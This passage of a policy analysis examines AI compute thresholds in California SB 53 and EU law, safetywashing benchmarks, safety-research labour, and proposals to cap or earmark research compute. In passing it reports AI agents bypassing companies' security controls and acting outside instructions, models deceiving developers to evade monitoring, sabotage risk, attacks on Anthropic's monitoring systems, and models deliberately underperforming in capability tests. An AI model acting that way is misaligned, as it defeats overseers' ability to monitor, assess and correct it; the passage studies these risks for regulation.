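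The state's reported explanation is less specific. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to compute or to the seriousness of the harm. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring is also reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposed confidential information could easily meet neither condition, whatever compute the models had used.

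OpenAI also responded by proposing changes to California's SB 53 that would not lower its compute threshold. In August, it asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 but now wanted it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

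Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its final version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. If the models were too small for SB 53, they would probably have been too small for SB 1047. Wiener's argument makes more sense if the problem was the definition of an incident.

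The compute threshold may therefore have been enough to exclude the incident, but it probably wasn't the only obstacle to reporting. If a legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, the same kind of incident might still go unreported.

California's November recommendations go beyond changing the compute threshold. They followed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. The official summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for wider incident reporting and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to build its successors. Testing during training would address the gap OpenAI identified, and standards for all developers would make the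 compute threshold less important.

### The dispute over 10^25

The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on what should count as a frontier model and a frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

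On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that it would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour established companies, which can absorb them more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

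McCandlish's disclosure four days later undermines that comparison. If some frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. A 10^26 threshold already misses models that legislators had in mind when they wrote "frontier" into the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills have tended to use high training thresholds. Those thresholds made more sense when the best models were also the ones trained with the most compute.

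Sacks's point about small companies is stronger. At DeepSeek's costs, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Under a law modelled on SB 53, that startup would face only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers, so the burden on startups depends heavily on whether legislators keep a revenue test alongside the lower compute threshold.

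A lower threshold would still miss some models that concern its supporters. The Carnegie Endowment cites DeepSeek's models as an example of systems below 10^26 operations that still carry risk, because US government tests found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a third of 10^25 operations.

Moving the threshold would also change which labs have a reason to game it. A leading lab planning to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would already be under a 10^26 threshold. To get under a 10^25 threshold, it would have to cut its training compute fivefold, which by the earlier cost model would far more than double its total costs, so it would probably accept the duties. A startup planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could get under the lower threshold with a cut of about a tenth. If a lower threshold does produce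 bunching, it should appear among companies like the startup, and researchers who look only at the largest labs would miss it.

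## Whether regulation draws researchers and money into safety work

A startup that crosses a compute threshold needs people who can test its model for dangerous abilities, and few people can do that well. It might train somebody new, which adds a safety researcher, or hire somebody who was already studying a harder problem that no law mentions. So far, AI laws have probably increased demand for testing and outside review, which was already growing. They seem to have done little for research into why models misbehave. Evidence from other sciences suggests that a field can grow under heavy regulation if enough money arrives with the rules, although each dollar may buy less research.

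### Research and compliance work

Safety research, as used here, produces new knowledge or methods that make AI systems less dangerous. Working out why a model deceives its users and building a monitor to detect that deception are both safety research. Compliance work produces whatever a law requires, such as a published framework, an incident report or a record that somebody ran a test.

Testing for dangerous capabilities can be both research and compliance. If a lab invents a better way to measure whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, other labs can learn from it. If the lab then runs the same test on its next five models and files the results, it learns whether those models are dangerous but little else. Repeating the test might well prevent a disaster, but it doesn't improve anyone's ability to make the next model safe.

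Suppose a law requires testing that takes ten people, and a lab already has six doing it. The law adds at most four. If the lab hires those four from university biology departments, the safety field grows by four people. If it moves them from a team that studies how models work internally, the field stays the same size and does less research. If it hires them from METR, METR loses four evaluators. A lab's headcount therefore can't show whether a law has increased or reduced safety research overall.

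### What the laws could add

A lab that has to evaluate its models or publish a risk framework may find it needs better tests than it has. Illinois's yearly audit requirement could also create a market for auditors. An auditor with several clients who must return every year can justify building its own tools or training junior staff, which is hard to do with one voluntary client.

Disclosure could help researchers who work for neither labs nor auditors. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. If several companies publish how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, a university researcher can compare their methods without asking anyone's permission. How much the researcher learns depends on how much detail the companies include.

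### What they could take away

Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The pool of experts is small enough that individual job moves are visible. Three AI policy experts credited on their report have since left independent research, one for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Technical specialists can likewise move from open-ended research to the teams that prepare a lab's evaluations.

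If a regulator names particular tests, labs also have reason to work on whatever raises their scores. That work helps safety only if the tests measure it, and many don't.

Finally, compute used for safety work can count toward a threshold. Europe exempts testing, but both Europe and the American states count the compute used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A lab just under a threshold could therefore cross it by doing this safety training.

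### Exempting safety training from the count

To fix this, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* letting developers leave work out of their cost and compute totals if it is done only to reduce risks to society and doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. A developer who claimed this exemption would have to write a justification that an auditor could check.

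The problem it addresses is probably small. Everything DeepSeek did after pre-training V3, including any safety training, took only 4.4% of the model's GPU-hours. Other labs may spend more, but if their figures are similar, refusal training could push a model over a threshold only if its total was already within a few percent of it. That margin is well within the error the European Commission allows in estimates, so the lab might not notice.

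The exemption could do more harm if labs abused it. Suppose a lab uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the lab persuades officials that 60% of the reinforcement learning only made the model safer, the counted total falls to 9.8 × 10^24, and the same model escapes the presumption of systemic risk.

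The lab could make a fairly good case, because much training improves both safety and capability. People comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that is more polite, less harmful and more accurate, so a model trained on their choices becomes both safer and more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar confusion over "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers increasingly use the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, which improves its mathematics. OpenAI published work of this kind in 2023, before it released its first reasoning model. An exemption for such work would cover some of the training that has raised capability most efficiently.

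Casper and colleagues foresee this and cite the work on safetywashing as a reason to demand an auditable justification. Officials could ask for the model's capability scores before and after the exempt step. That would work if refusal training were a separate last stage, but not if a lab mixed safety and programming tasks in one long run. The requirement might at least encourage labs to keep their safety training separate, which would make it easier to study.

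Europe's narrower exemption seems better for now. A test that doesn't change a model's parameters can't make the model more capable, so officials have little to argue about. The case for Casper and colleagues' version would be stronger if safety training came to use a large share of a lab's compute.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for a model's other properties. To find out how often benchmarks allow it, Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with general ability:

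1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The single score captured about 71% of it.
3. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.
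4. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability probably measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

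| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions | 78% |
| TAP | It resists automated attempts to get round its safeguards | −43% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
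| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. One example is GPQA, which its creators meant for experiments on scalable oversight. A subset of its questions, GPQA Diamond, supplied much of the evidence on reasoning and inference described earlier. TruthfulQA scores had an 83% correlation with training compute. If a law with a compute threshold also set a target for TruthfulQA, a lab could meet the target by training a larger model, which the law treats as a sign of danger.

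A target for resisting attacks, or for lacking dangerous knowledge, would be harder to meet just by making models more capable. More capable models did worse on tests of these properties, so a lab would have to do some safety work to keep its scores from falling.

Small choices in how a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20% correlation on the same questions. The Brier score also gives credit for correct answers, whereas the other measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. A regulator who picked the Brier score would mostly be rewarding knowledge.

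A benchmark that correlates with capability across models can still be useful. Researchers can apply two safety methods to the same model, which holds capability fixed, and see which raises its TruthfulQA score more. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers stop making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They also note that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although its correlation with capability was 77%. Their data come from models available by mid-2024, and a benchmark that tracked capability then may behave differently now that the best models score near its maximum.

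Ren and colleagues add that companies do more safetywashing when regulators are watching, but they give no data for this. Labs were choosing flattering benchmarks before any compute law took effect, so such laws can't be the only reason they do it. Current laws mostly let each lab choose its own tests. This avoids fixing a bad benchmark in law, but it lets labs pick tests on which a more capable model automatically looks safer.

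### Evaluators inside the labs

The number of people working on AI safety rose before most of the laws applied. Rough estimates put the number working full time on technical AI safety at about 300 in 2022, with another 100 in policy and other non-technical work. By 2025, the estimates were about 600 and 500. Europe's legal duties began only in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. Some employers may have hired in expectation of rules, particularly after the 2023 US executive order, but public interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

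Non-technical staff grew fivefold while technical staff doubled. This could be because the prospect of regulation mainly created work for people who write, interpret and criticise rules, or because charities and think tanks found it easier to hire policy analysts than researchers who can analyse how a model works.

A count of safety papers would be harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues point out that a safety team's work is often labeled safety research automatically, and that researchers describe their projects as safety work to win grants. If a law made the label more valuable, the number of safety papers could rise even if nobody changed what they studied.

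Outside evaluation has grown quickly since late 2025. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly undermines the people using it. The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the company's policy on outside assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

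METR did research as well as review in this period. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations for embedded assessors.

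Labs that give evaluators access allow them different degrees of independence. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Anthropic gave up any veto in October but can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic names compute and training information among the things it can't publish but wants evaluators to see, which is useful for anyone studying the effects of compute laws.

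American state law didn't require any of this, since California has no audit requirement and Illinois's has yet to take effect. Anthropic cites its own commitment from the month before and a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Sizov links the timing to a series of incidents since late August in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. The companies may also have hoped to shape future laws or make them seem unnecessary. The state laws are therefore at most an indirect cause of the growth in embedded evaluation, though Europe's mandatory evaluations probably help sustain it.

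The new arrangements could soon run short of people. If five companies each wanted six embedded evaluators, they would need 30 people, or 5% of the technical safety workforce estimated for 2025. If only a fifth of that workforce had the right skills, those 30 would be a quarter of the qualified people. Accenture's involvement is encouraging because a large consulting firm can bring in staff who weren't already doing safety research. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Newcomers will need time to gain that expertise.

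### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters

American biologists came under much stricter regulation after the anthrax attacks of 2001, in which spores sent through the mail infected 22 people and killed five. The rules at the time covered laboratories that shipped or received dangerous pathogens, but not those that merely kept them, so the FBI probably couldn't get a complete list of laboratories with anthrax. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes the laws that followed. The USA PATRIOT Act barred several groups of people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing listed pathogens. A second law in 2002 required laboratories to register what they held and submit the names of everyone with access for a security check. By the end of 2012, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

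Some scientists feared that the rules would hold back work on vaccines and treatments and so leave the public less safe. To test this, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, analysed published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover.

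The field published more papers each year, had more authors and attracted more newcomers. Institutions collaborated more, and the work didn't become concentrated in a few of them. But authors also left the field at a higher rate, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost two to five times as much as before.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
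|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Morse gives the paper counts. Research on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, also became more expensive, so part of the cost increase had nothing to do with the rules. Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

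Even these figures may overstate the burden, and Morse cautions against blaming the rules alone. The government spent heavily on defence against biological attack after 2001. Money for secure buildings or drug development produces few papers, and each extra dollar usually achieves less when a field's budget grows very fast.

Dias and colleagues found that strict rules didn't drive scientists out of a field that the government was eager to fund. This is only partly reassuring for AI researchers, because present AI laws impose duties without funding research. If safety researchers' costs rose 1.5-fold, the smaller increase, found for Ebola, they would produce about a third less on a fixed budget. The AI laws are narrower, though. The pathogen rules covered every laboratory that held a listed organism, whereas California's law places no duties on a university group studying a small AI model.

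### Stem cells and who can adapt

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but only in laboratories physically separate from their federally funded ones. Most of the approved lines were of little use for treating patients because mouse cells had contaminated them.

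Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect on follow-on research by counting how many papers by American and foreign scientists cited earlier breakthroughs each year. They compared citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells with citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy didn't cover. If American science had been losing ground generally, the American share of citing papers should have fallen in both fields.

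Relative to this comparison, American follow-on research on embryonic stem cells was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

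The wealthy universities had found other funding. Harvard set up an institute that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its scientists ran a second laboratory for the work that federal grants couldn't support.

The decline in 2001 came early for a policy announced that August, because a project took at least six months to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election had already discouraged scientists. AI safety research could suffer in the same way if, for instance, universities avoided studying dangerous capabilities because they weren't sure what a coming law would allow.

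California responded to the federal limits in 2004 by setting aside $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of other states used to estimate how California would have done without the money. California produced 20% more stem-cell papers than the synthetic state, with little sign of a change in their average quality.

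AI laws don't withhold money from safety research, so they are unlikely to cause a fall of 59%. The difference between institutions is more likely to apply to AI labs. A lab with thousands of employees can set up a compliance team and let its researchers keep doing research. At a startup that has just crossed a threshold, the only person who understands the model's risks may also have to write the framework.

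### What the new research replaces

In *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp and Newell (2012) asked whether companies that do more energy research do less research of other kinds. They found that a rise in energy research didn't reduce research spending in sectors that did none of it. But within companies, a rise in alternative-energy patents came with fewer patents of other kinds.

An earlier version, Popp and Newell (2009), used patent applications filed between 1970 and 1999 by 31 companies with some alternative-energy patents and 13 with patents on cleaner cars. Each additional alternative-energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent of another kind. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the variables meant to isolate cause from effect were weak. The analysis found no such displacement among the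 car companies, but there were only 13.

The published version attributes the displacement to companies' choices rather than a lack of money. A lack of money forces companies to drop even projects that would have been profitable, whereas companies that can choose drop those that have become less worthwhile, which policymakers may welcome. In the earlier version, 12 oil companies tended to have a smaller share of refining patents in years when they had a larger share of alternative-energy patents (a correlation of −0.70). The correlation between the shares of alternative-energy and pollution-control patents was weaker, at −0.39. Some negative correlation is inevitable because shares must add up to 100%, but alternative-energy work seems to have displaced fossil-fuel work more than other environmental work.

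The equivalent at an AI lab would be a manager who staffs a new evaluation team with people from capability research. Safety would benefit both from the added staff and from their leaving capability research. But if the lab has a fixed number of safety positions, the same law makes the manager choose between evaluations and other safety research. Frontier labs have as much money as the car companies, but they can't quickly hire more specialists, however much they spend.

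Popp and Newell (2009) also mention a case closer to AI regulation, in which firms had to meet a legal standard. The economist Roediger-Schluga surveyed firms affected by Austria's tighter standards for solvents and similar pollutants, and found that most had cancelled or postponed other research to make room for environmental research. The firms had to do this work largely with the researchers they already employed. Postponed projects may resume later, so the survey can't show how much research the firms lost for good.

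### Which safety work gains

| Kind of work | Main pressures | Likely effect of present laws |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Europe requires it; labs were already doing it | Gains, mostly as repeated tests |
| Outside auditing | Illinois will require it; voluntary reviews came first | Gains, especially from 2028 |
| Security and incident monitoring | Europe requires both; the states require incident reports | Gains |
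| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Counts towards the threshold but uses little compute | Hardly changes |
| Studying why models misbehave | No law requires it, and it needs some of the same people | Loses staff time unless labs hire |
| Research at universities and small nonprofits | Gains data from disclosure, may lose staff to labs and auditors | Could go either way |

As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, the gains should go mostly to work that an official can inspect. Some of that work will be valuable, because today's tests are poor and a lab that must run one has reason to improve it. Losses are most likely in work that may produce nothing for years, such as explaining how a model's internal workings lead it to deceive. Nobody has measured such a loss in AI, and it is probably small at the largest labs.

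A loss of research into the causes of misbehaviour would be easiest to see at a medium-sized lab in Europe, where the duties are heaviest. If the lab publishes less of this research after training a model above 10^25 FLOP, while similar labs below that threshold don't, regulation would be a plausible reason. Staff records would be better evidence than publications, because they would show whether the researchers had left, moved to capability work or started writing evaluations.

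The cases from biology also suggest that legislators can offset such losses by funding the research they want. California's $3 billion led to more stem-cell papers while the federal limits were still in force, and spending on biodefence expanded the field just after it had become much harder to work in. An AI law could do something similar by funding grants or requiring labs to set aside a share of their compute for the research. If the law only requires evaluations, labs will mostly spend the money on evaluations.

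## Proposals to limit or earmark research compute

Current laws count the compute that went into a finished model. Newer proposals would regulate research directly, mostly by capping work that makes AI more capable or requiring a minimum of work that makes it safer. None of these proposals is in force, so nobody has observed how labs respond to such a rule. The closest evidence is a disputed promise by OpenAI and a voluntary delay at Anthropic.

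### What each proposal would count

Most of the proposals are a response to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor. In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state have the power to cap it. The Governor of California describes it as a model designing its successor "without human input". A lab could easily escape a cap that used those words by keeping one engineer to approve each design and changing nothing else.

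California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check those reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which would give a lab near fifth place a reason to appear slower than it is.

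News reports disagree about how automatic the limits would be. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on the share of compute for self-improvement and a mandatory wait before labs use new models to train others, with the state's emergency services office adjusting both every quarter. A report the next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the office could impose limits only after certain findings. Data Governance Signal adds that it would have to consider less burdensome options first. The difference matters for research because a lab would plan around a certain cap but might bet that a discretionary one won't be imposed. The legislature will also consider a bill from Senator Jerry McNerney to temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement.

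The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed plans. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a maximum level of risk. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead proposes an international agreement that would limit each training run, as Ruiloba Portilla explains.

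| Proposal | Limit | Likely pull on research (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendation | A power to cap recursive self-improvement; no figure | Keeping a person nominally in charge |
| Becker's bill | Possible caps and waits, and a minimum share for risk mitigation; no figures reported | Efficiency under a cap, relabelling under a minimum |
| Lifland and colleagues, minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Relabelling; safety work that uses a lot of compute |
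| Lifland and colleagues, older models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Getting more out of old models |
| Larsen and Dean | 15% for capability research, in the case they modelled | Smaller experiments, theory and efficiency |
| MIRI team | No training run above 10^24 FLOP and no post-training above 10^23; approval needed above 10^22 | Algorithms, data and inference |

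### Smaller experiments under a cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with an invented company. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research and another 2% for customer use that later becomes training data, which also counts as capability work. Other customer use takes 19%, programs that monitor for misuse take 4%, and research that has little effect on capability takes 4%. Most of the rest is idle. To reduce capability work from 66% of its compute to 15%, the company would have to cut that work by more than three-quarters.

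A cap on research compute would give a lab's researchers a strong reason to learn as much as possible from each operation. They could test more ideas on small models, spend longer on theory before running anything, and look for training methods that need less compute. Hicks's argument about scarce inputs applies much better to a cap than to the present disclosure laws, because a cap would make every additional experiment harder to run. But a lab confined to small experiments might miss ideas whose benefits appear only in large models.

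Larsen and Dean forecast that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think this delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

A cap on the share of compute used for capability work also loosens as a company grows. If the invented company's total compute rose 4.4-fold, 15% of it would equal the amount it used for capability work before the cap. Anthropic's spending on compute has recently been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the company would return to its earlier amount in little more than a year, although its rivals without a cap would be far ahead by then. It would also have to find a use for the other 85%, which could mean cutting prices or offering more free use. Lifland and colleagues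 would welcome some of this, since their plan deliberately moves compute to customers.

The results of efficiency research also remain useful after a cap ends, so a lab that expects a cap to be temporary could spend the interval collecting ideas to try at full scale afterwards. Lifland and colleagues raise a related problem with long international agreements, which could leave so much compute unused that AI would advance very quickly if an agreement collapsed. They are less worried about this with a domestic rule because they expect it to be short. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

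### Relabelling under a minimum share

A minimum share for safety creates a different temptation, because much research improves both safety and capability. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers, 35 for research that only improves capability, 5 for research that only improves safety, and 20 for work that does some of each, such as training a model to reason in steps that people can check. A new law requires the lab to show that 25% of its compute goes to safety. What the lab must do depends on how officials classify the 20 mixed units.

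| Rule for mixed work | Safety share before the lab changes anything | Capability work it must convert to pure safety research |
|---|---|---|
| All of it counts as safety | 25% | None |
| Half of it counts | 15% | 10 units |
| None of it counts | 5% | 20 units |

Under the most generous rule, the reported share rises from 5% to 25% without any change in the researchers' work. The lab wouldn't have to lie, because most people there could sincerely describe the mixed work as safety research.

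Larsen and Dean take the strictest approach, counting anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Mixed research therefore can't avoid the cap, but it has to compete for the same 15% as work that only improves the product, and a lab in a race will often choose the product work. Some of the research this displaces could be important. For example, a technique for supervising models smarter than their supervisors would probably also make those models more useful, so a lab would have less reason to develop it under this rule.

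Becker's bill could have a simpler version of the problem. Data Governance Signal describes the protected category as "risk mitigation", whereas White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes a split between AI safety research and advancing innovation. Risk mitigation might include programs that screen customers' requests, which may well prevent harm but won't explain why a model deceives people. If it does, the invented company can report 8% instead of 4%. In Larsen and Dean's example after reallocation, 11% goes to such screening, partly because a company that serves more customers has more requests to screen, and another 11% goes to non-capability research. That company could therefore report 22% for risk mitigation, with only half of it going to research.

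A minimum share also changes which safety research is attractive. If the invented company had to raise its non-capability research from 4% of compute to 25%, each of its safety researchers would have about six times as much compute unless it hired more of them. The easiest ways to use it would be running larger evaluations, training many copies of a model or setting AI agents to work on safety problems. Some of that would be valuable. But a researcher who mostly needs time to think would not help the company meet its quota, so the minimum would favour compute-heavy experiments over theory, while a cap on capability research would favour theory.

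### Making labs publish

Lifland and colleagues would let a company use the 25% for nearly any research, as long as it published the results and the code, because they don't want auditors to judge which research counts as safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

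In the worked case, the lab could still relabel its 20 mixed units, but only if it published the results. It would probably relabel the parts it didn't mind sharing and keep the rest in the other column. The publication requirement would therefore discourage relabelling but not prevent it. A rule that made labs publish more work like OpenAI's 2023 research on step-by-step feedback could also speed up the field as a whole, even if no single lab gained an advantage.

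The publication rule would also have drawbacks for safety research. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company may not want to use its best code and models in experiments that it has to publish, and safety research on outdated systems is less useful. They would let companies withhold details such as a model's design, and auditors would decide on further redactions case by case. They would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress.

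Even then, they expect some of the safety research to advance capability. They forecast that under the full plan, 70% of compute would go to customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capability research. They assume the safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research, which would make the effective share twice the official figure.

For an agreement with China, the AI Futures Project goes further and recommends making all AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could find out which research is frightening and stop doing it. If everything were public, a lab would have no reason to disguise capability research as safety research to keep it secret, or to avoid publishing it, so it might do less of both.

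### Checking the split

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an auditor could verify a company's figures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and whether its output feeds into training.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability and other work, and convert time on different chips into a common unit.
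3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The auditor would select projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If 10% of the compute listed as non-capability research were actually capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling, and a project that serves both purposes would pass as non-capability research in a short description.

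Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would work against companies trying hard to evade it, but they argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. They are most concerned about misclassified work and compute outside the company's own records, because both can occur without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a lab that moved its experiments to a contractor or university partner would appear to have cut its research.

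The limits could also change in response to what auditors find. Becker's bill provides for quarterly adjustment, and Lifland and colleagues would tighten the shares if tests showed capability rising too fast. This is the ratchet effect again, since a lab that reveals a breakthrough gets less compute next quarter. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might try to make their models underperform in tests of AI research ability. They propose letting auditors train the models further on such tasks, which should bring out hidden skill, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it taught its models to underperform.

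In the long run, they would prefer to cap risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab could then earn permission to continue by using safer designs or better monitoring, which a compute cap doesn't reward. But they concede that assessing near-term risk may do little for long-term alignment research, and that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe.

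### Making new models wait

Limiting which models can do research avoids the question of what counts as safety, at least at first. Under the nine-month rule, a lab could use as much compute as it liked for research, but not its newest models. Lifland and colleagues forecast that this would allow faster progress than minimum shares would while AI is less capable, and slower progress later, when they think extra time is most valuable.

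The rule would probably push labs toward older models. A lab would have reason to build better scaffolding for last year's model, let that model reason for longer, and finish training a specialised research model early so that its nine-month period could start. Regulators would have to decide whether further fine-tuning restarts that period. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if labs abused them. Regulators would again have to distinguish exempt research from the rest.

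According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is short for a company that releases models every few months, so the wait probably hasn't changed what Anthropic's researchers study. It does show that a lab can separate a model's release from its use in research, which any longer wait would require.

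### Banning large training runs

The MIRI team's limits are far stricter than any current law. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than three times what the agreement would allow. The reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is seven times the separate limit on post-training. A lab therefore couldn't respond to the ban on large training runs by shifting the compute to reasoning, as Kaplan warns it might if a limit covered only pre-training.

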